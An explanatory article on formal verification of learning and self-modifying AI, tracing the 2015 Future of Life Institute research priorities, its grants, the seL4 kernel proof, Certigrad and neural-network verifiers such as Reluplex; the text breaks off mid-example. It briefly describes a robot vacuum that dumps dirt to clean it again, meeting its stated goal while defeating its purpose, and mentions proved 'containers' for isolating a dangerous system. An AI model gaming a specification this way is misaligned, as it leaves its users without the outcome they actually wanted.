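# Formal verification of learning and self-modifying AI: the 2015 research priority and what came of it

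## What did the 2015 research priorities ask of formal verification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, as modelled, satisfies a stated requirement in every case the model covers. Engineers use it on computer chips, security-critical software and vehicle controllers, where a rare fault can do serious damage and testing covers only a small part of what might happen. They write the requirement in a formal language and call the result the specification.

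In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, put formal verification on a list of research priorities for artificial intelligence (AI). It asked for verification to cover systems that learn their behaviour from data and systems that rewrite themselves, as well as conventional programs.

### The documents

Several texts from 2015 carry nearly the same title. The central one is the 23 January version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and was president of the Future of Life Institute. Many others commented on their draft.

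The list accompanied an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. More than 8,000 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind. It calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and the attached list gives the particulars. The letter mentions formal methods once, in a series of contributing fields that starts with economics and law. The signatures are therefore good evidence that researchers supported work on safety, but they are rather weak evidence of a desire for proofs.

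*AI Magazine* printed a revised text in its fourth issue of 2015, and it circulates online as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Its passages on verification match the January version almost word for word. The only substantive cut is a sentence proposing research into "strong statements about the performance of machine learning algorithms".

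A longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, reproduces the same passages and adds questions for people who might apply for funding. GiveWell recounts in *Future of Life Institute grant* that Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation after a conference in Puerto Rico that January, and that the institute soon issued a call for proposals with a document that expanded on the priorities.

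### What a proof claims

Russell and colleagues defined four areas of research based on the ways an AI system can fail. Verification addresses the question "Did I build the system right?", and validity addresses "Did I build the right system?" Security concerns manipulation by outsiders, and control concerns what people can still do once a faulty system is running.

The 2015 research priorities gave the general form of a verification theorem as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Here φ (phi) is the environmental assumption, meaning whatever the proof takes for granted about the world in which the system runs, and ψ (psi) is the specification.

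A small example shows how the two parts work. Suppose that a car never exceeds 20 metres per second. Let φ be the assumptions that obstacles stand still, that the sensor reports every obstacle, and nothing else, from at least 55 metres away, that the brakes engage within half a second of a report, and that they then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. Let ψ be the requirement that the car never hits an obstacle. The car covers at most 10 metres in half a second and at most 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it stops within 50 metres, at least 5 metres short of the obstacle. This arithmetic covers every speed up to the limit and every position of the obstacle, which are infinitely many cases and so could never all be tested by driving.

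According to Russell and colleagues, a verified system can still turn out badly in two ways. The first is that the assumption φ is false. On an icy road, if the brakes slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, stopping from full speed takes 110 metres, and the car crashes even though the theorem is still true. The second is that the system meets the requirement ψ but people dislike the result. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

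The two failures can also combine, so that a system does harm by satisfying ψ when φ does not hold. If the car's sensor reports nonexistent obstacles, the controller satisfies its specification by braking hard on an open motorway.

Proof cannot resolve the second difficulty. Russell and colleagues observed that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, and that nobody can verify the specification itself, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against. In discussing security, they added that verification is only as strong as its assumptions, so they knew that the guarantees they were requesting would be conditional.

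Programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers. A verifier is sound if it reports "proved" only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts, either with a proof or with a counterexample, which is a specific case where the system violates the specification.

The car illustrates both. A crude verifier might round the reaction time up to one second. It would then calculate a stopping distance of 60 metres, more than the sensor's 55-metre range, and fail to prove a property that is true. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. A verifier that left out the reaction time would calculate 40 metres and approve a car whose sensor reaches only 45, although that car needs 50. This verifier is unsound, which is a much worse defect because its users would trust a false result. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no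 verifier can be both sound and complete for all programs and all properties, so a sound verifier can be complete only for a restricted class of questions.

The 2015 text defines verification in two ways, and the difference affects any judgement of what came of it. In the list of four areas, verification means how to "prove" that a system has certain formal properties. A page later, it means methods that yield "high confidence" that a system will satisfy formal constraints. The second definition is looser because it allows statistical evidence as well as proof.

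### Systems assembled from parts

The first target was autonomous systems made of separate components. Russell and colleagues pointed to progress with ordinary software, in particular the seL4 operating-system kernel and HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA for high-assurance software. They concluded that developers should be able to run AI systems on verified software and also to verify the designs of the AI systems themselves, especially designs that keep their parts distinct.

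The parts come from the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig: a model that predicts what will happen, an estimate of the current state of the world, a utility function that scores outcomes, a policy that selects actions, and a learning element that improves the others. If each part has its own guarantee, the guarantees might combine according to how the parts connect.

In the simplest case, the combination is a chain. Suppose the state estimator satisfies "if φ₁ then ψ₁" and the policy satisfies "if φ₂ then ψ₂". If the estimator's guarantee ψ₁ implies the policy's assumption φ₂, then the pair satisfies "if φ₁ then ψ₂". But the policy's actions change what the estimator observes next, so φ₁ comes to depend on ψ₂. The argument then risks being circular unless someone can show that it holds at the first step and carries over from each step to the next.

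Russell and colleagues acknowledged that "we lack the formal 'algebra'" to define, explore and rank more complex designs, such as agents with several layers, agents that mix quick reactions with deliberation, and agents that reason about their own reasoning. Such an algebra would be a set of rules for deriving a system's guarantees from the guarantees of its parts.

In its discussion of long-term research, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggests that even very large systems could have certain kinds of safety guarantee if the theory of combining components were well understood. It also notes that formal tools are hard to apply to physical systems, especially those not designed with verification in mind, and calls for a general theory linking functional specifications to physical states of affairs.

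### Systems that learn

Russell and colleagues thought AI differed from traditional software mainly in its environment. The correctness of an ordinary program is defined relative to a fixed and known machine, but a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part, so φ is partly guesswork. They suggested that one might instead prove that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, and leave the real environment out of the theorem. This makes the proof feasible but weakens the guarantee, since a system can act correctly given its beliefs even when those beliefs are false.

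The same ignorance is one reason designers use learning, and learning makes verification harder. The guarantees then available for learning systems were mostly statistical, and a calculation about plain testing gives an idea of how hard they are to obtain.

Suppose an engineer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails in fewer than one trial in a million. If the true failure rate were one in a million or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be at most (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/1,000,000). For this chance to be no more than 5%, n must be at least 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about 3 million. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 4.7 million trials in total. Showing a rate below one in a billion takes about 3 billion trials without a failure.

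These numbers are also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use, and the system does not change in the meantime. A proof needs no trials and covers rare cases as well as common ones, but it holds only under φ, and measurements are needed to find out whether φ is true of an actual road or brake. The two methods are therefore partly complementary. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, take a similar view of cyber-physical systems (CPS), in which computers control physical processes, as in self-driving cars and drones. They consider it intractable to ensure the safety of such systems by testing alone, and think proof can reduce the testing needed by ruling out large classes of bad behaviour at the design stage.

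Learning theory generalises the calculation. Its typical result has the name "probably approximately correct", or an ε-δ bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule that the system has learned will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. In the simplest textbook version, the learner picks one rule out of N candidates and the chosen rule fits all the training examples. The guarantee then holds if the number of examples is at least

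(1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

With a single candidate rule, ε at one in a million and δ at 5%, this gives the test engineer's figure of 3 million. The ln N term raises the requirement because the rule was chosen after seeing the data, and it can be enormous. A neural network with a million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. Even an error rate of 1% would then require about 2.2 billion examples. Trained networks commonly do far better than this worst-case bound suggests, but that does not turn good results on test data into a guarantee.

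Russell and colleagues made the same complaint in general terms, noting that most such bounds apply to "somewhat unrealistic" settings. One is supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) when every example comes independently from the same source. Another is reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) with a single, simple agent that can observe everything relevant. Even in these settings, they judged the necessary sample sizes prohibitively large.

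The 2015 research priorities listed neighbouring fields that might help, including adaptive control theory and the verification of robots and of "hybrid" systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, but noted that these fields face the same difficulties. They also cited early attempts to verify neural networks, and partial programs, in which the designer fixes the structure of the behaviour and leaves the rest to learning. All of this came on top of the older problem of proving that code correctly implements the intended learning algorithm. The priorities concluded that "much remains to be done" before anyone could be highly confident that a learning agent will come to satisfy its design criteria in realistic conditions.

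### Systems that modify themselves

The third target, which appears only among the long-term priorities, is systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession". A proof about the original program is not enough for such systems, because the program that eventually runs may be one that no person wrote or examined. Either the proof must cover everything the system could turn into, or each new version must come with its own proof.

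Testing also works poorly here. If every new version needs 3 million trials, a hundred versions need 300 million, and the system must remain unchanged during each round of testing.

A system that uses formal proof to check its successors has to reason about the reliability of reasoning much like its own, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious way of doing so. Russell and colleagues wrote that it was "not yet clear whether or how this problem can be overcome", or whether other verification methods of similar strength would face a similar one. The longer *survey of research questions* asked whether anyone could construct "self-trusting agents" that make correct decisions about changing themselves. It said that even an impractical, purely theoretical example would be enlightening, which suggests how early the work was.

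### Doubts in the survey

In the survey, members of the institute's own circle also questioned whether formal verification was the right tool. After repeating the January passages, they raised the possibility that the best way to gain confidence in large AI systems lies in the methods and standards of software engineering "rather than in formal verification". They added that formal verification might be the best method in the long run but prohibitively expensive, at the decisive moment, for the teams closest to building a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people).

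In either case the useful work would be more mundane. The survey asks which kinds of programming error are the most hazardous, and offers candidates:

- errors that lie dormant in ordinary tests and surface in larger or longer runs, such as numbers that outgrow the memory reserved for them, or rounding errors that accumulate
- errors that arise from differences between libraries, hardware or operating environments, for instance in the code that runs computations on graphics processors
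- errors that occur in practice and vanish when a programmer looks for them with debugging tools
- errors that are hard to reproduce because they depend on chance, such as the order in which parallel processes happen to run

The proposed remedies are equally practical. Programming languages could raise an alarm by default when a number overflows, and someone could look after the quality of the most popular machine-learning libraries. These measures would make certain accidents less likely, with little enough effort that a hurried team might adopt them, but they would not establish that a system satisfies ψ.

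The survey does recommend proof for one other task, building "containers" to isolate a potentially dangerous system. It suggests trying to prove that the containing software, or at least its key components, behaves as intended. A container is a conventional program with a comparatively narrow purpose, so this is much less demanding than proving something about the system inside.

### What the grants paid for

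The institute announced its first grants on 1 July 2015. Revathi Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million, with money from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. The institute's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. Three of the projects are directly about formal verification.

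The largest of them went to André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University. *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016) lists a recommended $200,000 for "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems". Platzer had developed KeYmaera, a verification tool for such systems, and applied it to ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. In his abstract, which the institute reproduced in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he concedes that the analysis took "non-negligible effort". That effort is worthwhile for a system used worldwide, and the grant was meant to reduce it so that less prominent systems could be analyzed in the same way.

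Alex Aiken of Stanford University was to receive $100,813 for "Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*. He argued for proof because AI software seems to "degrade gracefully" when it contains errors. A fault in an ordinary program often causes a crash or an absurd answer, but a fault in a learning program may only make its answers slightly worse. This is hard to distinguish from the normal imperfection of learning, so tests tend to miss it. Aiken proposed to write several standard algorithms for probabilistic inference, which update beliefs in the light of observations, and to prove each implementation correct. Each algorithm has its own notion of correctness and draws on a different area of mathematics, so the project also had to build a library of formal mathematics. The project addressed the older problem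 from the priorities list, whether the code does what the algorithm prescribes, and left open whether the resulting beliefs are true.

The smallest grant, $36,750, was for the project with the most distant goal. It was to go to Ramana Kumar, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, for "Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning" (Revathi Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*). The partial solutions proposed for the problem of self-trust existed only as proofs on paper, and proof software handled self-referential reasoning poorly. Ramana Kumar planned to implement toy agents that use these solutions, partly to learn where the difficulties lie and partly to interest the developers of proof software in them.

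Together the three grants come to $337,563, or about 5% of the $6.5 million. Stefano Ermon of Stanford was to receive $250,000 for a closely related project, *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*. Exact methods of probabilistic reasoning do not scale to large problems, and most approximate methods that do scale offer no formal guarantee of accuracy. Ermon wanted methods that scale and also provide "certificates" of accuracy, on the model of formal verification. With his grant included, the share rises to about 9%.

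None of the four grants paid for proofs about a trained neural network, although such networks were already the leading method for recognising images. Another grantee, Fuxin Li, studied the reliability of deep networks and noted that changes to an image that were too slight for the human eye to see could sharply increase their errors. But his project aimed to produce estimates of confidence, not proofs.

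The programme also supported a project at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, that openly criticised the proof-based approach. In the project's abstract, the applicants argued that proofs about self-improving systems rest on idealised assumptions about the world, and that Löb's theorem, closely related to Gödel's, makes such systems lose trust in their own successors. They added that finding a modification that is both useful and provably beneficial takes either tremendous foresight or an intractable search. They preferred systems that change themselves in small, reversible steps and keep a change only if experience supports it. This avoids the logical obstacle but makes safety depend on testing again. Experience can quickly show that a change is sound when failures are frequent and mild. When the feared failure is a one-in-a-million event that cannot be undone, testing still requires the 3 million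 trials, and reversing the change afterwards does not help.

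## What had verified software achieved, and how much of it carries over to AI?

The 2015 request for proof had a precedent in seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, a team in Sydney finished a mathematical proof that seL4 does what its specification requires. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* gives seL4 as its first example of progress.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware. Every other program depends on it, so a single fault in the kernel can undermine the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept very small by leaving jobs such as controlling devices to ordinary programs. The kernel described in *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

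### How the seL4 proof works

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail inside Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software in which people write proofs that a small trusted program can check). The abstract specification states what each operation does. The executable specification states how the kernel does it, including which data structures it uses. The C code adds details such as memory layout. The developers produced the executable specification by writing a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translating it into Isabelle automatically. They then wrote the C version by hand to make it fast.

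The scheduler, which decides what the processor runs next, shows how the levels differ. In the abstract specification, it may choose any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. In the executable specification, it searches queues from highest to lowest priority and takes the first ready program. The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays.

A refinement proof connects two of these levels through a relation R that defines when a detailed state of the kernel matches an abstract one. Suppose a detailed state s matches an abstract state σ, and the detailed kernel can move from s to s′. The team had to show that the abstract kernel can then move from σ to some state σ′ that matches s′. If the two kernels start in matching states, the abstract kernel can therefore keep matching the detailed one after every step.

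The scheduler takes the ready program with the highest priority, which is one of the choices the abstract specification allows, so the step passes. If it chose a program still waiting for input, that step would match nothing the specification allows, and the proof would fail there.

Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Anyone proving a further property of the kernel can therefore usually work with the abstract specification, which is a third as long. The theorem also implies that, under its assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never enters an endless loop and cannot be subverted by a malformed request from another program.

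Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. One is that any pointer the kernel might use leads to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants. Each takes a lot of work to prove because it has to be checked against the whole kernel. Proving that a list stays well formed, for example, requires proving that no operation in the kernel damages it.

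### What the proof cost

The complete proof is 200,000 lines long, including its libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, so there are about 27 lines of proof for each verified line. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into work specific to seL4.

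Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take only 6 person-years, because the tools now existed. They also argued that the cost of verification compares well with that of conventional certification at a high security level, which by an industry rule of thumb would cost $87 million for a system of this size and provide much less assurance.

Student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to another type of processor uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and verification then uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips. For example, the interrupt controller reports the value 0xFF when there is nothing to handle, but in one place the code checked for zero instead. Many of these slips could crash the kernel or open a security hole. The comparison makes proof look somewhat better than it should, since the C code had seen only light use by then, but it shows how many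 ordinary mistakes can survive in a small program written by experts from a precise design.

The cost does not end with the first proof, because changing the code means repairing the proof as well. Klein and colleagues recorded what several kinds of change had required:

| Change to the kernel | Effort to verify it again |
|---|---|
| Local optimisation with no visible effect on behaviour | Low, and roughly in proportion to the size of the change |
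| New operation combining a short sequence of existing ones | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | About 1 person-year |

The last change affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof, because it broke invariants that much of the rest depended on. The proof effort a change requires therefore depends heavily on how far its effects spread.

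Verified software remained rare because it took so much labour. At 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, a library of a million lines would need nearly 1,500 person-years, and even at the more optimistic rate of 6 person-years it would need 800. This extrapolation is crude, since some code is easier to verify than a kernel. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021), lecture slides by one of the kernel's designers, still describes theorem proving as "very labour-intensive", but notes that automatic solvers had by then proved simple systems correct. AI systems that write proofs could reduce the labour further.

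### What stayed outside the theorem

Every verified program depends on assumptions about its environment, which the 2015 priorities call φ. For seL4 in 2009, φ included the correctness of the hardware, the compiler, the assembly code, the processor's cache management and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code. The team relied on ordinary testing for some of the instructions that keep the caches consistent. A fault in anything assumed correct could make a running kernel misbehave without contradicting the theorem.

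The specification could also be wrong. Klein and colleagues accepted that an implementation proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. They answered that the abstract specification is shorter and uses simpler concepts than the C code, so people can examine it more easily, and that whole classes of error, such as stray pointers, cannot occur.

The assumption that the compiler was correct was particularly awkward. A compiler translates C into the binary code that the processor runs, and a faulty one can turn a correct program into incorrect code. Engineers can remove this assumption in two ways.

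One is to verify the compiler, so that a single proof covers the translation of every program it accepts. Xavier Leroy did this with CompCert. Klein and colleagues cite his verified optimising compiler for PowerPC processors as evidence that the gaps in their own proof could in principle be closed with more resources. They could not use that version without changes because their verified kernel ran on an ARM processor.

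The seL4 team instead verified the compiler's output for one program. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code. According to the blog microkerneldude, this removes the risk of a buggy or compromised compiler, and the risk that the compiler's developers and the kernel's developers interpreted C differently.

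Later work closed other gaps too. The 2009 measurements had included a fast route for messages between programs that was not yet part of the verified code, and the later work by Klein, Andronick and colleagues covers such a route. It also includes a proof that the kernel enforces access rights correctly. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* lists further extensions to system start-up, to Intel's 64-bit processors and to ARM's support for running several operating systems on one machine. The proof thus became a long-term programme of maintenance and extension. Such work cannot remove the hardware from φ, because a proof about software can only use a model of the processor, and a real chip may differ from that model.

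### Why a trained network is a different object

The 2015 priorities cited DARPA's HACMS programme alongside seL4 and quoted a description of HACMS as a "clean-slate, formal methods-based approach". "Clean-slate" means that engineers design the software afresh with proof in mind. seL4 was also designed this way, which is one of three advantages it had over a trained neural network.

The first advantage was a fixed machine model, and in a narrow sense a network has one too. It computes with multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, and the processor's documentation defines the result of each. Russell and colleagues had stressed the difficulty that a designer knows the environment only in part. That difficulty arises when the network's output controls something in the world.

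The second advantage was that people could write the specification. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, and it refers only to things that exist inside the computer, such as memory regions and permissions. For a network that should report every pedestrian in a camera image, the specification would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that definition, which is the main reason for using a network. Engineers can write narrower specifications, for instance that slight changes to an image must not alter the answer, and programs can search for proofs that a network meets them.

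The third advantage was that people had designed the code to make the proof easier. The seL4 developers gave up several ordinary features of C, including jumps to arbitrary points in the code and calls to functions through pointers, and let the kernel respond to interrupts only at a few chosen points. They found that these restrictions often improved the design. By contrast, a training algorithm adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors on examples, and nothing in that process favours numbers that are easy to reason about. No designer can explain which invariants the numbers maintain, so a person attempting a proof in the style of seL4 would have no known invariants to start from.

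Maintenance would also be much harder. Changes to seL4 took little work when they were local, but retraining a network can alter all of its weights at once, which is more like the kernel's hardest changes than its easiest.

### Verified software beneath an AI system

The seL4 result is nevertheless useful to AI in a more modest way, because the kernel theorem assumes almost nothing about the programs that run on the kernel. The proof allows such a program to change any memory it has access to, arbitrarily. Klein and colleagues note that the theorem therefore covers all possible user behaviour, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious". A neural network is one such program, so the theorem holds regardless of how the network was trained or what it computes.

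Suppose a car's computer runs three programs on seL4: a network that detects obstacles, a brake controller and an entertainment system. If the engineers have set the access rights correctly, a fault in the entertainment system cannot overwrite the brake controller's memory. This guarantee is valuable, and it would be a sensible basis for the proved "container" that the longer survey of 2015 had proposed. But if the network fails to report an obstacle, the kernel will still deliver the wrong message to the brake controller, because the proof guarantees only that messages arrive as sent, not that they are accurate.

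The 2009 proof also covers only a kernel running on a single processor, whereas large neural networks use many processors at once, often graphics chips. The proof would not cover the drivers for those chips, which would run as ordinary programs outside the kernel.

The 2015 priorities were similarly measured about the security benefit. They discussed SAFE, another DARPA programme, which aimed to build protections into hardware and software together. They said that such work cannot eliminate every flaw but could greatly reduce vulnerabilities like Heartbleed, an error in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. AI systems benefit from this as much as other software does.

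### Verified learning software: Certigrad

Proof can also apply to the training program, where errors are hard to notice, as Alex Aiken had argued in his grant proposal. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes an example from Theano, an established machine-learning library. One user's model kept getting worse during training. It took various experiments and comparisons with other systems for the developers to conclude that a programming error was the most likely cause, and they had still not found one when the paper appeared.

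Selsam and colleagues built a new training system, Certigrad, and proved its central algorithm correct in the proof assistant Lean. They explain their method with a small function called softplus, log(1 + eˣ). Suppose that a programmer needs its gradient, the rate at which it changes with x, and writes

1/(1 + eˣ).

The programmer then asks Lean to prove that this is the gradient for every x. Lean applies the rules of calculus and reduces the task to showing that

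1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

This is false in general, so the proof cannot be completed, and the right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have written. A test might have missed the mistake, because both formulas equal one half at x = 0. At x = 2, the wrong formula gives about 0.12 and the correct one about 0.88.

Certigrad applies the same method to a much larger calculation. Training usually works by computing the gradient of a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and then adjusting the model's parameters to reduce it. In the models that Certigrad handles, some steps are random, so the true loss is an average over all the random outcomes. Computing that average exactly is usually impractical. The program instead samples some outcomes and estimates the gradient from them by an algorithm called stochastic backpropagation. The main theorem is

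E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇ E[cost(g, X)].

Here g is the model's structure, θ its parameters and X the randomly sampled values. E is the average over those values, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The left side is the average of the program's estimates, and the right side is the true gradient. The theorem shows that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that individual estimates may be too high or too low but are right on average.

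Selsam and colleagues discovered several of the theorem's preconditions while trying to prove it. For example, certain parts of the model must have gradients whatever the random outcomes, and the integrals that define the averages must exist. They wrote another program that proves these conditions for particular models, and used it on a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress data and reconstruct it. While proving a faster version of the algorithm, they also found two errors in their own code, although the code was short and simple.

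Their work also shows how a proof can mislead. To save time, they took standard facts of mathematics as axioms without proving them, and they deliberately left some necessary conditions out of the first draft. A single false axiom can make every statement provable. For example, if x/x = 1 held for all x, including zero, one could derive 0 = 1. They later corrected the axioms and repaired the proofs without having to change the program.

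Verification did little to slow training. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, Certigrad reduced the loss as quickly as TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and took 7% longer for each pass through the data. To reach this speed, Selsam and colleagues used an existing library, Eigen, for the heavy calculations and assumed it was correct. They also proved their theorem for exact real numbers, while the running program uses rounded ones. They acknowledged that using rounded numbers "technically invalidates the specification", but regarded rounding errors as a separate and well-understood problem.

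The Future of Life Institute helped to pay for this work. Selsam and colleagues credit its grant 2016-158712, which most likely came from Aiken's award in the 2015 round, since he also worked at Stanford and his project is the closest match in subject. A 2015 award could have a grant number beginning with 2016 because, as Open Philanthropy explains, the institute issued multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants. The link to Aiken is still an inference, and Percy Liang, one of Certigrad's three authors, also had an award in the 2015 round. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, lists a recommended $255,160 for his project on detecting failures and making AI predictable.

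Certigrad directly answers one request in the 2015 priorities, for proof that a program correctly implements the intended learning algorithm. It proves almost nothing about the model the algorithm produces. Unbiased gradients do not ensure that training will settle on good parameters, and the main theorem does not cover the rule that updates the parameters or the choice of data. If someone removed every 7 from the collection of handwritten digits, Certigrad's gradients would still be correct for the remaining images, but the model would have no chance to learn what a 7 looks like.

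## How can a program prove something about a trained neural network?

A neural network verifier works on the finished network, whereas Certigrad's theorem covers the training program. The verifier takes the network's weights and a specification, and tries either to prove that the specification holds for every input in a stated range or to find a counterexample.

### What existed in 2015

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* could cite only three works on verifying neural networks. In the first one listed, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella verified a network with three hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output). The network predicts the position of the end of a robot arm along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. They trained it on 141 simulated positions, all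 within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace, and wanted to prove that its predictions would always stay within that range.

The neurons applied the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve that is hard for automatic solvers to handle. Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes of width p. The curve rises by at most p/4 over a distance p, so narrow boxes fit it closely. The boxes allow every output the real network can produce, so any property proved for the boxes also holds for the network. But they also allow outputs the network can't produce, so a violation may not be real. The program therefore runs the real network on the input that caused the violation. If the network's output doesn't violate the property, the program narrows the boxes and tries again.

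In about six seconds, the program proved that the prediction never strays more than 0.575 metres from the centre. This limit is 64% wider than the desired one. Most of the excess came from the network itself, since the program also found inputs that push the prediction past 0.55 metres, although a standard statistical check had put the typical error at 0.024 metres. Greater precision took much more time. The solver settled an easier question in 0.13 seconds with boxes of width 0.5, but needed about 27 hours with boxes of width 0.005.

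Progress after that was slow. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their own verifier handled networks with 300 neurons by exploiting the simple shape of a function that many modern networks use.

### Why the number of cases explodes

That function is the ReLU, max(0, x). A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies the ReLU to the sum. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

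Once someone specifies which neurons are active, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. Take a network with two neurons that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x from −1 to 1. It has three linear pieces:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | inactive | inactive | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | active | inactive | x |
| 0.5 to 1 | active | active | 1 − x |

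The remaining combination is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. The table shows that f never exceeds 0.5, so the specification f ≤ 0.6 is true.

Checking one piece is easy, because standard methods can find the largest value of a linear formula under linear constraints, even with thousands of variables. But there can be too many pieces to check one by one, because each additional neuron can double the number of combinations. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these will be impossible, but a verifier has to determine which ones.

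Katz and colleagues gave a reason to think that no shortcut works for every network. The problem, they argued, is NP-complete. This places it among a large family of search problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check, but for which nobody knows a method of finding solutions that stays fast on all large cases. They showed how to turn a well-known member of the family into a question about a network. In that problem, one has to choose true or false for each of many variables so as to satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

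1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 when at least one of a, b and c is true and 0 when none is. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n only if every clause holds. A program that could always decide quickly whether this network's output can reach n would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

The published proof had gaps. A network's inputs can be any real numbers, so the proof added neurons to force each input close to 0 or 1, but these neurons also allowed one half. With every input at one half, any puzzle would count as solved. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof and found that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They also found that the difficulty comes from choosing which ReLU neurons are active, because the problem can be solved in reasonable time for any number of inputs if the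 number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

These results concern the worst case. Many programs for other NP-complete problems do well on the cases engineers care about, and Katz and colleagues hoped theirs would too.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex takes its name from the ReLU and the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear programs, which are problems of linear equations and limits on variables. The simplex method gives every variable a trial value. It then corrects the values that fall outside their limits, one at a time, until all the limits hold or it can show that they cannot all hold at once.

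Reluplex uses this procedure to look for a counterexample. It represents each neuron by two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and a for the value after it. The connections between layers are linear equations, so they go into the linear program. Reluplex keeps the rules a = ReLU(b) in a separate list and allows the variables to violate them temporarily.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose y must stay below 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. Reluplex looks for an x in that range with y at least 0.5. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = a₁ + a₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the inputs to the two ReLUs and a₁ and a₂ are their outputs. All values start at zero.

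1. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep y = a₁ + a₂ true, it also raises a₁ to 0.5.
2. Now a₁ is 0.5 while b₁ is still 0, which breaks the first ReLU rule. Reluplex raises b₁ to 0.5.
3. The equation b₁ = x then requires x = 0.5, and b₂ = −x requires b₂ = −0.5.
4. The second ReLU rule still holds, since ReLU(−0.5) = 0 = a₂. Nothing is left to repair, and x = 0.5 is a counterexample.

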